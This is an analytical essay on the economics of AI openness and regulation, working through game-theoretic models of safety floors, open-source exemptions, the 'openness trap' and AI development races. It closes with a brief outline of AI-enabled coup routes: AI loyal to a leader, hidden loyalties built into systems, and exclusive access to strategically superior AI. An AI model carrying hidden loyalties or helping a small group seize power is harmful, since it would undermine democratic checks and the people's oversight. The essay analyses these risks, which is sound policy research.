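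A laboratory's commercial interests can lead it to release a model too soon or restrict it too much. Landolt and colleagues expect defenders' head start to be too short, because the laboratory loses revenue while it withholds the model from the public. Commey points out that controlled access also protects subscription income and makes customers dependent, so a laboratory that does not bear the losses of excluded defenders may restrict its model too much. Early access also benefits the recipients, and several of Anthropic's launch partners compete with companies that had to wait.

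Sharing the findings could reduce the need to choose who gets the model. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to collect reports of flaws found with AI, check and rank them, and pass them on to the government and to companies that run critical infrastructure. A water company could then learn about a flaw in its pumps without having the model. According to Commey, the White House said in the announcement that the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking reports, but gave no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws. The clearinghouse's staff also have to decide who hears about a flaw first, and each recipient could leak it.

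## How firms respond to partial openness and to partial regulation

Companies can react to rules about AI models in ways that undo the rules' benefits. A company may do less safety work because the law obliges someone else to do it. It may publish just enough of a model to qualify for an exemption, or raise its prices when it has to publish more.

Three economic models describe how firms respond to partial openness or partial regulation. Each has a base developer, which builds a general AI model, and an adapting firm, which fits that AI model to a particular use such as medical screening. In one of the economic models, partial regulation is worse than either no regulation or strict regulation, but this result concerns regulation, not openness. In the other two, an intermediate level is sometimes the best option.

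### A safety rule for the adapting firm alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak rule that regulates the uses of AI but not the underlying technology can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. Many people would prefer to regulate only the uses, because the risks of a medical chatbot differ from those of a grammar checker.

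In the simplest version of their game, safety is a single number that starts at zero. The base developer raises it to b, and the adapting firm then raises it further to s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. Each firm's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds. Suppose that each firm earns 1 for every unit of final safety and has a cost coefficient of 1. Their profits are then

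base developer: s − b²,

adapting firm: s − (s − b)².

Without a rule, the adapting firm adds safety until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5. The base developer knows this, so it expects to earn b + 0.5 − b², which is highest at b = 0.5. Final safety is therefore 1.0, and each firm makes a profit of 0.75.

Suppose that a regulator requires the adapting firm to bring the product's safety up to 0.9 or leave the market. The product already exceeds 0.9, but the base developer can now stop investing altogether. If it does, the adapting firm has to supply all 0.9 at a cost of 0.81, and it stays in business because it still makes a profit of 0.09. The base developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9, since it no longer spends anything on safety. Final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

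A floor of 1.2 works better, raising final safety to 1.2. If the base developer invested nothing, the adapting firm would earn 1.2 and pay 1.44, so it would leave and neither firm would earn anything. The base developer therefore invests just enough, b, to keep the adapting firm in the market. The adapting firm breaks even when (1.2 − b)² = 1.2, which gives b = 1.2 − √1.2, or about 0.10.

By the same arithmetic, only floors between 0.75 and 1.0 backfire. A base developer that invests nothing earns an amount equal to the floor, as long as the adapting firm stays. Lower floors change nothing because they don't beat the 0.75 the developer would otherwise earn. Floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety to the level of the floor, so the lowest of them do the most damage. A floor just above 0.75 reduces the product's safety by almost a quarter. Floors above 1.0 exceed the safety the firms would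 have achieved anyway.

Final safety is 1.0 with no rule, 0.9 with a weak rule and 1.2 with a strict one. A weak rule therefore leaves safety lower than either no rule or a strict rule, a result that the theory of second best allows for.

Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this form in which both firms get a share of the revenue, some weak floor backfires. If the floor is only slightly below the safety level that the firms would reach without a rule, the base developer can cut its investment and let the adapting firm make up the difference. Final safety and revenue then fall only slightly. The base developer saves more on safety work than it loses in revenue, because the adapting firm was making a profit and can absorb a good part of the cost.

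How much harm this does depends on which firm has the stronger position in negotiating revenue. If the base developer in the example received only a fifth of the revenue, floors between 0.9 and 1.0 would backfire. If it received four fifths, the range would start at about 0.61. Backfiring is therefore a bigger danger when a few powerful base developers supply many weak adapting firms. The effect can also be very small. In the example Laufer and colleagues use for their proof, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49.

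### Rules for both firms

A second floor, on the base developer, can prevent the backfiring. With a floor of 0.9 on the adapting firm, the base developer gains from cutting back only if it can reduce its own investment below about 0.39, because 0.9 − 0.39² is roughly the 0.75 it earns without a rule. If the law requires it to invest at least 0.5, it invests 0.5, and the adapting firm then chooses to go to 1.0. If the law requires only 0.3, the base developer would invest 0.3 and final safety would still be 0.9, so regulating both firms does not always prevent the backfiring.

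| Floor for base developer | Floor for adapting firm | Safety of the base model | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Adapting firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| none | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| none | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The rules in the last row leave everyone better off than no rules would, with higher final safety and higher profits for both firms, even though the rules only take options away from the firms. Each firm benefits from the other's safety work but pays only for its own, so each does too little. They could agree to do more, but the adapting firm moves last and would gain by breaking the agreement once the base developer had paid for its share. A legal minimum makes the agreement credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this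 may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

There is a less flattering explanation in the same table. A rule that binds only the adapting firm raises the base developer's profit from 0.75 to 0.90 or 1.19 and takes nearly everything from its partner. A base developer that wants governments to regulate uses and leave models alone may sincerely believe that this is where the risks are, but it would also profit from the policy. (The table assumes that the two firms do not renegotiate the split once they know the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that backfiring survives such bargaining in their example, under several theories of how firms bargain.)

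In the fuller version of the game, the firms also choose how well the product performs. Laufer and colleagues solved this version for nearly 50,000 combinations of floors and revenue shares. Floors again backfired when they were a little below the unregulated level of safety and fell mostly on the adapting firm. In another example, with one base developer and three adapting firms, a floor of 1.2 on the adapting firms made two of the three products less safe and lowered the sum of their safety levels. Adding a floor of 0.8 for the base developer improved safety without reducing performance.

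The result relies on the assumption that one firm's safety work can replace the other's. This is plausible for a filter against abusive language, which either firm could build, but less so for the choice of training data, which only the base developer can make. If an adapting firm could not make up for the base developer's neglect, it would have to leave the market, so the base developer would have a reason to keep investing in safety. The game also doesn't model whether the base developer publishes its weights. It applies to partial openness only indirectly, because open-weight models let many more firms become adapting firms, and the weaker kind of rule could target any of them.

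### Exemptions for open models

Some governments encourage openness by exempting open models from rules that apply to closed ones. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the models. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models the Act classes as a systemic risk, mainly the most capable ones.

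An exemption creates a line, and a developer just below the line bears the full cost of the rules. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study where a regulator should draw it. Openness, written ω, runs from 0 to 1. The regulator chooses a threshold and a penalty p, which is what the rules cost a developer whose model falls below the threshold. Let a be the performance of the base model and q its performance after the adapting firm has improved it. The profits are

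base developer: (εω + δ(1 − ω))q − aω − cq(1 − ω) − p,

adapting firm: (1 − δ(1 − ω))q − (q − a)²/ω − cqω,

where the base developer pays p only if ω is below the threshold. A more open model brings its developer less revenue (the share δ applies only to the closed part) and more reputation, measured by ε. The term aω is the work of documenting and releasing the model, and c is the cost of running it, which shifts to the adapting firm as openness rises. Dividing by ω makes a closed model very expensive to improve.

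The developer of a strong base model (a = 1, δ = 0.9, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01) earns 0.89 minus the penalty if it keeps the model closed. Opening the model to a threshold of 0.3 would earn it 0.40, so it does this only if the penalty is above about 0.49. Opening the model to a threshold of 0.8 would lose money, so no penalty can make the developer do it.

| Penalty | Threshold of 0.3 | Threshold of 0.8 |
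|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | stays closed and pays | stays closed and pays |
| 0.6 | opens to 0.3 | stays closed and pays |
| 1.0 | opens to 0.3 | withdraws the model |

In the cells where the developer stays closed and pays the penalty, the rule makes no model more open, but the regulator still has to check the models. If the firms negotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule, as Qiu and colleagues assume, the adapting firm loses too, because the base developer obtains a larger share to make up for the penalty. In these cells, light pressure for openness leaves both firms worse off than no pressure, and more pressure can be worse still, until the penalty is high enough to change the developer's decision.

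"Worse" here refers only to the two firms' profits. The penalty represents compliance with other rules, which presumably have some purpose. If the documentation helps the authorities find a dangerous fault, the public may gain even though the model stays closed. Qiu and colleagues do not include that benefit, so the firms' lost profits are not necessarily a loss to society.

### When half-open is best for both firms

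In the same game, an intermediate policy can work better than either extreme when the base model is weak. Qiu and colleagues set a = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and c = 0.01. Without regulation, the base developer keeps the model closed and earns 0.047, while the adapting firm earns 0.049. The final product's performance is 0.102, barely above the base model's.

Suppose the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.05, and the firms agree on δ = 0.8. The base developer now earns 0.061 by opening the model halfway and only 0.029 by keeping it closed, so it opens the model. The adapting firm improves the model to 0.249, and its profit rises to 0.104.

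The firms would not reach this outcome without the penalty. If they agreed on the same split without it, the base developer could keep the model closed and earn 0.079, leaving the adapting firm with 0.02. The adapting firm can foresee this, so it would reject the split. As in the game with safety floors, the law lets a firm make a credible promise, in this case to open the model.

Full openness would be even better for the adapting firm, which would earn 0.34, but the base developer would lose 0.04 and so would not release the model. Their combined profit would be higher than in the half-open case. If someone paid the base developer to publish everything, for instance out of public funds, full openness could be better than the half-open case. Without such a payment, half-open is the best outcome that both firms will accept.

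Qiu and colleagues conclude that policy should change as models improve. When base models are weak, requiring developers to open them can help both the developer and the firm that adapts the model. When base models are strong, developers have more revenue from closed models to lose, and the requirement can at most shift profit from the developer to the adapting firm. The European exemption is consistent with this in one respect, since it excludes the models that the Act classifies as most capable and most dangerous.

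It may not fit in another respect. According to Qiu and colleagues, the Act denies the exemption to open-source products that make money. In the example above, the base developer opens the model because it keeps a share of the revenue. If taking that share meant losing the exemption, its only gain from opening the model would be to its reputation. It would then be 0.034 worse off by opening the model, so it would keep it closed. So a condition that seems to protect the meaning of open source could prevent the only kind of openness that both firms would have chosen.

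### Models that are open in name

When the law favors open models, developers have a reason to call their models open even if they aren't. They already had commercial reasons to do so. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 study *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI*, which Qiu and colleagues cite, uses "open-washing" to mean marketing a model as open source while keeping essential parts of it hidden.

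Some of the disagreement is over what "open source" means. Traditional open-source software comes with its source code and no restrictions on who may use it or for what. Qiu and colleagues report that some definitions for AI require developers to disclose every component, including the training data, while companies often count any model with downloadable weights, even if the licence limits commercial use. By the stricter definitions, most well-known open-weight models are not open source. Governments also differ. Singapore's framework for generative AI calls for all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model, while a bill in the US Congress mentioned open-source models as possibly exempt from its disclosure rules but did not define them.

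The definition matters because, in the game, a developer that complies opens its model only as far as the threshold requires. In the example with the weak model, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 while keeping the split the same would raise the base developer's profit from 0.061 to 0.072 but reduce the final product's performance from 0.249 to 0.114. Developers therefore gain from a lax definition even when it defeats the purpose of the exemption, and one should expect them to lobby for it.

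*Open (for Business)* (2023) argues more broadly that powerful companies use the language of openness to strengthen their position as governments consider regulating AI. By releasing partly open models, they can set the standards that others build on and benefit from the unpaid work of open-source contributors. Such motives are hard to establish, but the games suggest that partial openness can be explained without assuming bad faith. In Qiu and colleagues' game, a company that only wants to maximise its profit opens its weaker models partway and keeps its strongest ones closed, which resembles Google's decision to publish Gemma and withhold Gemini.

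In terms of information, a false claim of openness can be worse than either full openness or an honestly closed model. The developer of a closed model has to show its documentation to the authorities, while the developer of a fully open model publishes enough for outsiders to examine it themselves. A developer that obtains the exemption while hiding how it trained and tested its model does neither, so both the authorities and the public may know less than in either of the other cases. Qiu and colleagues rule out this deception by assuming that the regulator can see how open a model is. How common it is under the European rules depends on how strictly the authorities check developers' claims.

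### The openness trap

A government could go further and order developers to publish everything. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) examines how an established base developer would respond to such an order. In the paper's game, the developer sets a high or low licence fee and a level of openness. Openness is an index of how easy the model is to adapt, and combines access to weights and architecture with documentation, tools and licence terms. In the second period, a rival developer enters with its own model, and the firm that adapts these models chooses between the two.

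Openness has two effects on the base developer. It makes the model cheaper to adapt, so the adapting firm uses it more and pays more in fees. It also gives away knowledge that makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt later. Working in the base developer's favour is what Xu and colleagues call the data flywheel, meaning that a firm that has used one model gets better at adapting that model. The strength of this effect is k. If Q is the adapting firm's effort in the first period and η is the openness that the base developer chose, the adapting firm stays in the second period when

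kQ ≥ η,

so that its experience with the old model is worth at least as much as the published knowledge that helps the new one.

The base developer has three strategies worth considering:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open the model completely, and lose the customer to the rival in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee and restrict openness enough to keep the customer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns a lot about it. This allows the developer to be much more open and still keep the customer.

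In the main numerical example, the adapting firm earns 5 per unit of use before fees, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can range from 0 to 1.5. The base developer profits most from Harvest for k up to 0.192, from Defend for k between 0.192 and about 0.237, and from Dominate above that. As k rises, openness starts at the maximum of 1.5, drops to about 0.3 when the developer switches to Defend, and jumps to above 1.1 when it switches to Dominate.

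Welfare in this game is the sum of all three companies' profits and the benefit to users. The last two rows below correspond to values in the figure Xu and colleagues use to illustrate the effect of a mandate. The other rows follow from the same formulas.

| k | Strategy without a mandate | Openness | Welfare without a mandate | Welfare with full openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 1.50 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
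| 0.20 | Defend | 0.33 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 1.29 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 1.41 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

A mandate always leads to the Harvest outcome. A developer that has to publish everything cannot keep its customer, so it has no reason to charge a low fee now in order to earn more later. If the developer was already choosing Harvest, the mandate changes nothing. If it was choosing Defend, it was already charging the high fee, so the mandate adds openness at no extra cost to the customer, and welfare nearly triples.

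Under Dominate, the mandate also raises the fee. At k = 0.26, the higher fee reduces the adapting firm's effort in the first period from about 5.4 to 3.1, and welfare in that period falls from 29.6 to 16.6. In the second period, the published knowledge makes the rival's model easier to adapt, and welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5. The loss of 13.0 exceeds the gain of 8.4, so society is worse off, which is the openness trap. At k = 0.25, the loss is 10.8 and the gain is 19.5, so the mandate is worthwhile.

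The trap therefore occurs in the model, but only under narrow conditions. In this example, it exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers. It also disappears in some of the variations that Xu and colleagues try, for instance if the adapting firm can use enough of its experience with one model to adapt another. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2025, described the trap as what happens when a regulator forces a dominating developer to be fully open, but the row for k = 0.25 shows that this description was too broad.

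The example also gives little support to half-measures. The partial openness that beats full openness is 1.41 on a scale that ends at 1.5, so the best arrangement is a nearly open model with a low price. At k = 0.26, a developer that published nothing would charge the high fee, and welfare would be only about 54. Under Defend, at k = 0.20, partial openness is slightly better than complete secrecy (56 against 50) and far worse than full openness. Partial openness is not the worst of the three options in either case.

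A 2024 version of the same paper apparently came closer to that conclusion. Qiu and colleagues describe a game in which the level of openness was fixed from outside and the adapting firms made the strategic choices. At intermediate levels of openness, the firms that came first held back their own improvements to compete with those that came later, and developers, adapting firms and consumers all ended up worse off than with no openness. This result does not carry over to the current version, which has a different mechanism because the base developer chooses how open to be and competes with another base developer. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the earlier result also compares intermediate openness only with no openness, and not with full openness.

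### Regulating one decision and leaving the other free

The trap arises because the mandate controls openness but lets the developer set the fee. If the law also kept the fee low, welfare at k = 0.26 would be about 168.8, higher than with no regulation or with the mandate alone. This resembles the result with safety floors, where regulation backfired when it applied to one firm but not when it applied to both. But the developer's profit would fall from about 9.5 to 2.8. The game assumes the base model already exists and leaves out the cost of developing it, and a developer that expected so little profit might not build another.

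Subsidies can produce a similar problem. Suppose a government pays adapting firms a small amount for each unit of use to encourage them to adopt AI. For some values of k, the subsidy makes the high fee more attractive to the base developer, because it can now sell more at that fee. The developer switches from Dominate to Defend, raises its fee by more than the subsidy, and makes its model less open. The adapting firm and its users end up worse off, despite the government's spending. For other values of k, the subsidy moves the developer from Defend to Harvest, which makes the model more open and benefits all the companies and users, at least before counting the cost of the subsidy.

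Xu and colleagues do not estimate how large k is for real companies, but they propose an experiment. Teams with different amounts of experience with one model would each adapt that model and a competitor's to the same standard. The difference in their costs would show how much of the experience is tied to one model.

Some evidence suggests that expectations about the future strongly influence how open companies are. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) use Hugging Face data on downloads and model features, along with developers' own documentation, to estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. On their account, companies accept the loss because outside developers who build on an open model generate knowledge that improves its successor and attracts more users later.

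This fits the idea that openness is an investment, but the estimate is indirect. Jamison and Yu assume that companies choose the level of openness that benefits them most, and they attribute any openness that short-term benefits cannot explain to long-term benefits. A company that opened its models out of principle, or by mistake, would look the same in their data. If they are right, voluntary openness is also less secure than it appears, because a company that stops expecting a return on it has good reason to stop publishing.

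### Catastrophic misuse

None of the three models includes anyone who wants to do harm. They include only companies, which sell products and either obey the law or leave the market, and customers, who benefit from better products. Qiu and colleagues assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, and say that a regulator would have to consider the safety risks separately. Xu and colleagues present the openness trap as one effect to weigh alongside safety and accountability.

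The omission can change whether a mandate for full openness is worthwhile. At k = 0.25, full openness raises welfare by 8.8 in the example above, so the mandate would be a mistake if publishing the additional material increased the expected harm from misuse by more than that. At k = 0.20 the gain is almost 98, and a harm of that size would matter much less. But there is no obvious way to compare these numbers with the expected harm from a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. The gains in the model come from a single adapting firm's market, while the harm could fall on people outside that market.

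A single index of openness also doesn't distinguish dangerous disclosures from safer ones. In the game that Xu and colleagues analyse, better documentation and published weights count in the same way because both make a model cheaper to adapt, but they carry very different risks of misuse. A company could make a hosted model much easier to build on by providing good tools and a stable interface, and still cut off someone who used it to develop a weapon, which it could not do after publishing the weights. A policy that required only cheaper adaptation might therefore get most of the economic benefit with much less of the risk, but the game can't be used to estimate how much because it treats documentation and weights alike.

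Laufer and colleagues judge a safety floor by the safety of the final product. For misuse, what counts is the safety that the base developer built in, because criminals who can get the base model do not need the final product and will ignore a rule that tells adapting firms to make it safer. In the worked example, the base developer's contribution to safety is 0.5 without a rule. It falls to zero with a floor of 0.9 on the adapting firm, and to about 0.10 with a floor of 1.2, the rule that seemed to succeed. Ordinary customers would be safer under that rule, but anyone with direct access to the base model would meet less resistance than without the rule.

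How much this matters depends on how the developer releases the model. If the weights are public, a determined attacker can remove many of the safeguards anyway, so the developer's neglect makes less difference to that attacker. With hosted access, the safeguards can hold, so a rule that discourages the developer from building them does more harm.

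## Racing between developers and concentration of power

A developer with a long lead over its rivals can stop for some months to make a dangerous model safer and still finish first, but one with a rival close behind may lose the race if it stops. Published weights and research help rivals catch up, so openness can make AI more dangerous even if no criminal ever downloads a model. Openness can also spread power more widely, which is one of the main reasons people want it. Partial openness might make the race closer while leaving power as concentrated as before.

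### How openness narrows a lead

Bostrom points out that developers who share the same algorithms and source code differ mainly in computing power and data. This makes the race between them close, which leaves the leader less room to delay its AI or slow it down for safety. If developers can only build the controls for an AI system once the rest of it is finished, and this takes six months, a team that stops to build them may lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader also can't use a safety method that makes its AI a hundred times slower and stay competitive if a rival will run its own at full speed. The more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one goes ahead without adequate safeguards.

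The British AI Security Institute estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, about as long as Bostrom's hypothetical pause. But how long a leader can pause without losing its lead depends on its nearest rival, which may be another closed company. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that in September 2024 the top two models were both closed, and users would have preferred the first one's answers to the second's only about 52 percent of the time. When closed rivals are that evenly matched, the leader gains little time by keeping its weights private.

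### What the teams know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race as a game. Each of n teams has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race is decided by capability rather than by cutting safety.

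The teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own (no information), only their own (private information), or everyone's (public information). With no information, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is ε times its 1/n chance of winning anyway. The two balance at s = μ/(en). When μ is below e, the chance of disaster is

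no information: 1 − μ/(en),

private information: 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)),

public information: 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, using the corresponding formulas where μ is larger.

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
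| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Ignorance is always safest in this game, but either private or public information can be the most dangerous condition. With private information, the danger comes from a weak winner, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, a strong runner-up creates the danger. As μ grows, the chance that all teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the runner-up is close to the winner. Under the game's formulas, private information is the most dangerous of the three conditions for any number of teams whenever μ < e < 1.

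So the middle condition can be worse than both ends, but it is a poor model of partial openness. Developers today know roughly how capable they are, so private information amounts to secrecy and public information to full disclosure. The game has no condition between those two. The first column is so safe because developers there don't know their own capability, and no policy can bring back that ignorance.

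Publishing a model's weights, unlike just revealing how good the model is, makes the teams more alike. In the game this means a smaller μ, which raises the danger in all three conditions. But sharing can also reduce enmity (e), as Armstrong and colleagues point out, which lowers the danger. With two teams and public information, the chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of μ to e. As an invented example, suppose that μ is 2 and e is 1 when the teams share nothing, which gives a 42 percent chance of disaster. If partial sharing halves μ but leaves the teams as hostile as before, the chance rises to 67 percent. If full sharing lowers μ to 0.5 but also cuts e to 0.1, because each team now expects to benefit from the other's success, the chance falls to 19 percent.

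Partial sharing is the worst of the three options here because it narrows the gap in capability between teams before it reconciles them. Bostrom argues that openness reassures nobody if the developer can end it at any time, which is a reason to expect the effects in that order. Full sharing might not reconcile rivals as thoroughly as this argument requires, particularly if the rivals are states.

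### Races with an element of luck

In the game above, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states race to build a dangerous military technology, and a state whose capability minus safety is k wins with probability

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mk′)),

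where k′ is its rival's score and e is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows without limit the game becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Having no information is again never more dangerous than having private information. Public information can make two states more cautious if it shows they are far apart, or push them to cut corners if it shows they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above 6. In less decisive races, private information is the most dangerous of the three conditions. At m = 6, a state in an even race that gives up a tenth of full safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 65 percent.

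The danger also grows if the loser's tests can cause a disaster as well as the winner's, because each state then controls less of the total risk and has less reason to spend on safety. This is relevant to open weights, which let many developers who are behind run and modify powerful systems, though the game has only two players.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik was instead a public demonstration by a close rival, and it also started a race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without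 setting off a race with its rivals.

Of these cases, the missile case is the closest to partial disclosure, because Soviet leaders made claims that nobody could check. Either proof of the true number of missiles or silence might have prevented the buildup. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the model, with one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, so the cases do not test it.

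### Why followers open their models

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a developer in a race would choose to open its models. Each developer i picks a level of openness aᵢ between 0 and 1. Its progress is

dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + the sum of Δⱼᵢaⱼ over its rivals j,

where dᵢ is what it achieves alone, δᵢ is what outside contributors add if it opens fully, and Δⱼᵢ is what it gains if rival j opens fully. Each developer wants to maximise its progress minus that of its best rival.

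Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader is at 10 and a follower is at 6. If the follower's opening its model would add 2 to itself and 1 to the leader, the gap would shrink from 4 to 3, so the follower opens. If the leader's opening its model would add 1 to the leader and 3 to the follower, the gap would shrink from 4 to 2, so the leader stays closed. The result is partial openness that nobody chose as a policy. Meta's history fits this pattern. According to Korinek and Vipra, its first Llama model was clearly behind the best models when it came out in 2023, and giving it away was the only way to be relevant in the market.

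In this model, partial openness cannot be worse than both full openness and full control. Total progress changes linearly with each developer's openness, and each developer's payoff is concave, so its value at half openness is at least the average of its values at the two extremes. But these properties come from the assumption that a half-open AI model brings exactly half the gains, which would fail if weights were worth little without the training data. The model also has no safety variable, so it can be used to explain why a follower narrows the leader's lead but not how dangerous that is.

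### What complete publication would do to the race

Bostrom's argument suggests that the danger from racing grows steadily with openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) argues instead that full openness would remove the reason to race, because no lab could get ahead if every lab published every finding immediately.

In Gan's model, labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk of catastrophe, by a minimum amount. For three competing labs, the minimum is 0.0825. Of this, 0.0075 arises because labs prefer earlier profits and each counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The other 0.075 arises because arriving first improves a lab's chance of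 commercial leadership. Under a rule that binds all the labs, the minimum is only 0.0025, because they all slow down together and no lab falls behind. Complete publication also gives 0.0025, because each lab's research advances a frontier that all of them share.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Months until AI surpasses top experts | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
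| Three closed labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four closed labs racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| One rule binding three labs, or complete publication | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

If full control means a rule that binds everyone, full openness and full control are both far safer than the race that occurs between those extremes. Gan does not calculate results for intermediate levels of openness but names three ways real releases fall short of the ideal: labs keep some research private, foreign rivals can read what the labs publish, and releases come with a lag, which restores part of the race.

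If full control means only that each lab keeps its own models closed, the labs still race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The risk under partial openness would then probably fall between the risks under full control and full openness. Partial openness could still be worse than both if late or incomplete releases let a fourth lab join the race without removing the reward for being first, which would raise the chance of catastrophe to 81 percent.

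The percentages are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the model to it. The model also leaves out misuse and the income that labs earn from customers while they race. Investors seem unlikely to pay for data centres that use 0.06 percent of their capacity for capability research. The benefit also depends on every lab publishing everything, because a single lab with a private research programme would again have something to win.

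The number of competitors also matters in other models of AI races. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn show in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) that having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains in an account of the paper that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources can reduce the danger when there are few firms, but increases it when there are many. If an open AI model works like a free resource, releasing it could therefore help in a small industry but do harm in a crowded one.

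Firms in a close race can still show restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a game in which two evenly matched firms both pause if their models are only a little more capable than safety research can handle, but race if their models are far beyond that point. Work that Gan cites finds that hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. Firms that publish their weights late and hide their newest results might therefore end up in a close race without the trust needed to slow it down.

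### Chips and unreleased models

When algorithms are open, computing power matters more because it is one of the few advantages left. Bostrom thinks this would tie influence over advanced AI more closely to existing wealth and political power. That may be better than leaving that influence to whichever laboratory happens to make a breakthrough. But if advanced AI is missing only a single idea, and enough computing power is already available, openness makes it more likely that a small group adds the idea and takes control.

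In 2024 the market for chips was much more concentrated than the market for models. Korinek and Vipra count 14 companies that had overtaken the original GPT-4 within about a year, some with open-weight models. Elon Musk's xAI took 17 months from its founding to reach the top three, which shows that a newcomer with enough money could catch up. Yet Nvidia had an estimated 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Large technology companies had also invested in most of the leading AI start-ups, so there were fewer independent centres of power than model developers.

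The strongest models may never reach the market. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described an unreleased system called Model 2 in August 2026, which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data and which it had no plans to release. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' most powerful models would ever be safe to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the options under debate: keeping future models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training stronger models. Neither company had announced a plan.

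Keeping a dangerous model internal prevents the public from misusing it. It also gives the company a capability that outsiders can't buy or examine and that can help build the next model. Meanwhile, weaker open-weight models may already be good enough for criminals. Suppose the harm from misuse is 0 under full control, 8 in this mixed regime and 10 under full openness, while the harm from concentrated power is 10, 7 and 0 respectively. The totals are 10, 15 and 10, so the mixed regime is the worst. If the other invented numbers stay the same, it remains the worst as long as its harm from concentrated power is above 2. Much of the disagreement about open models is in effect about how large that harm is.

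### The danger of a seizure of power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government, or to rule without elections, has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to shoot and officials can refuse orders. AI that could do their work would weaken that check. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to such a takeover in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to them personally. Developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that a government or army then adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is exceptionally good at strategy, persuasion or hacking.

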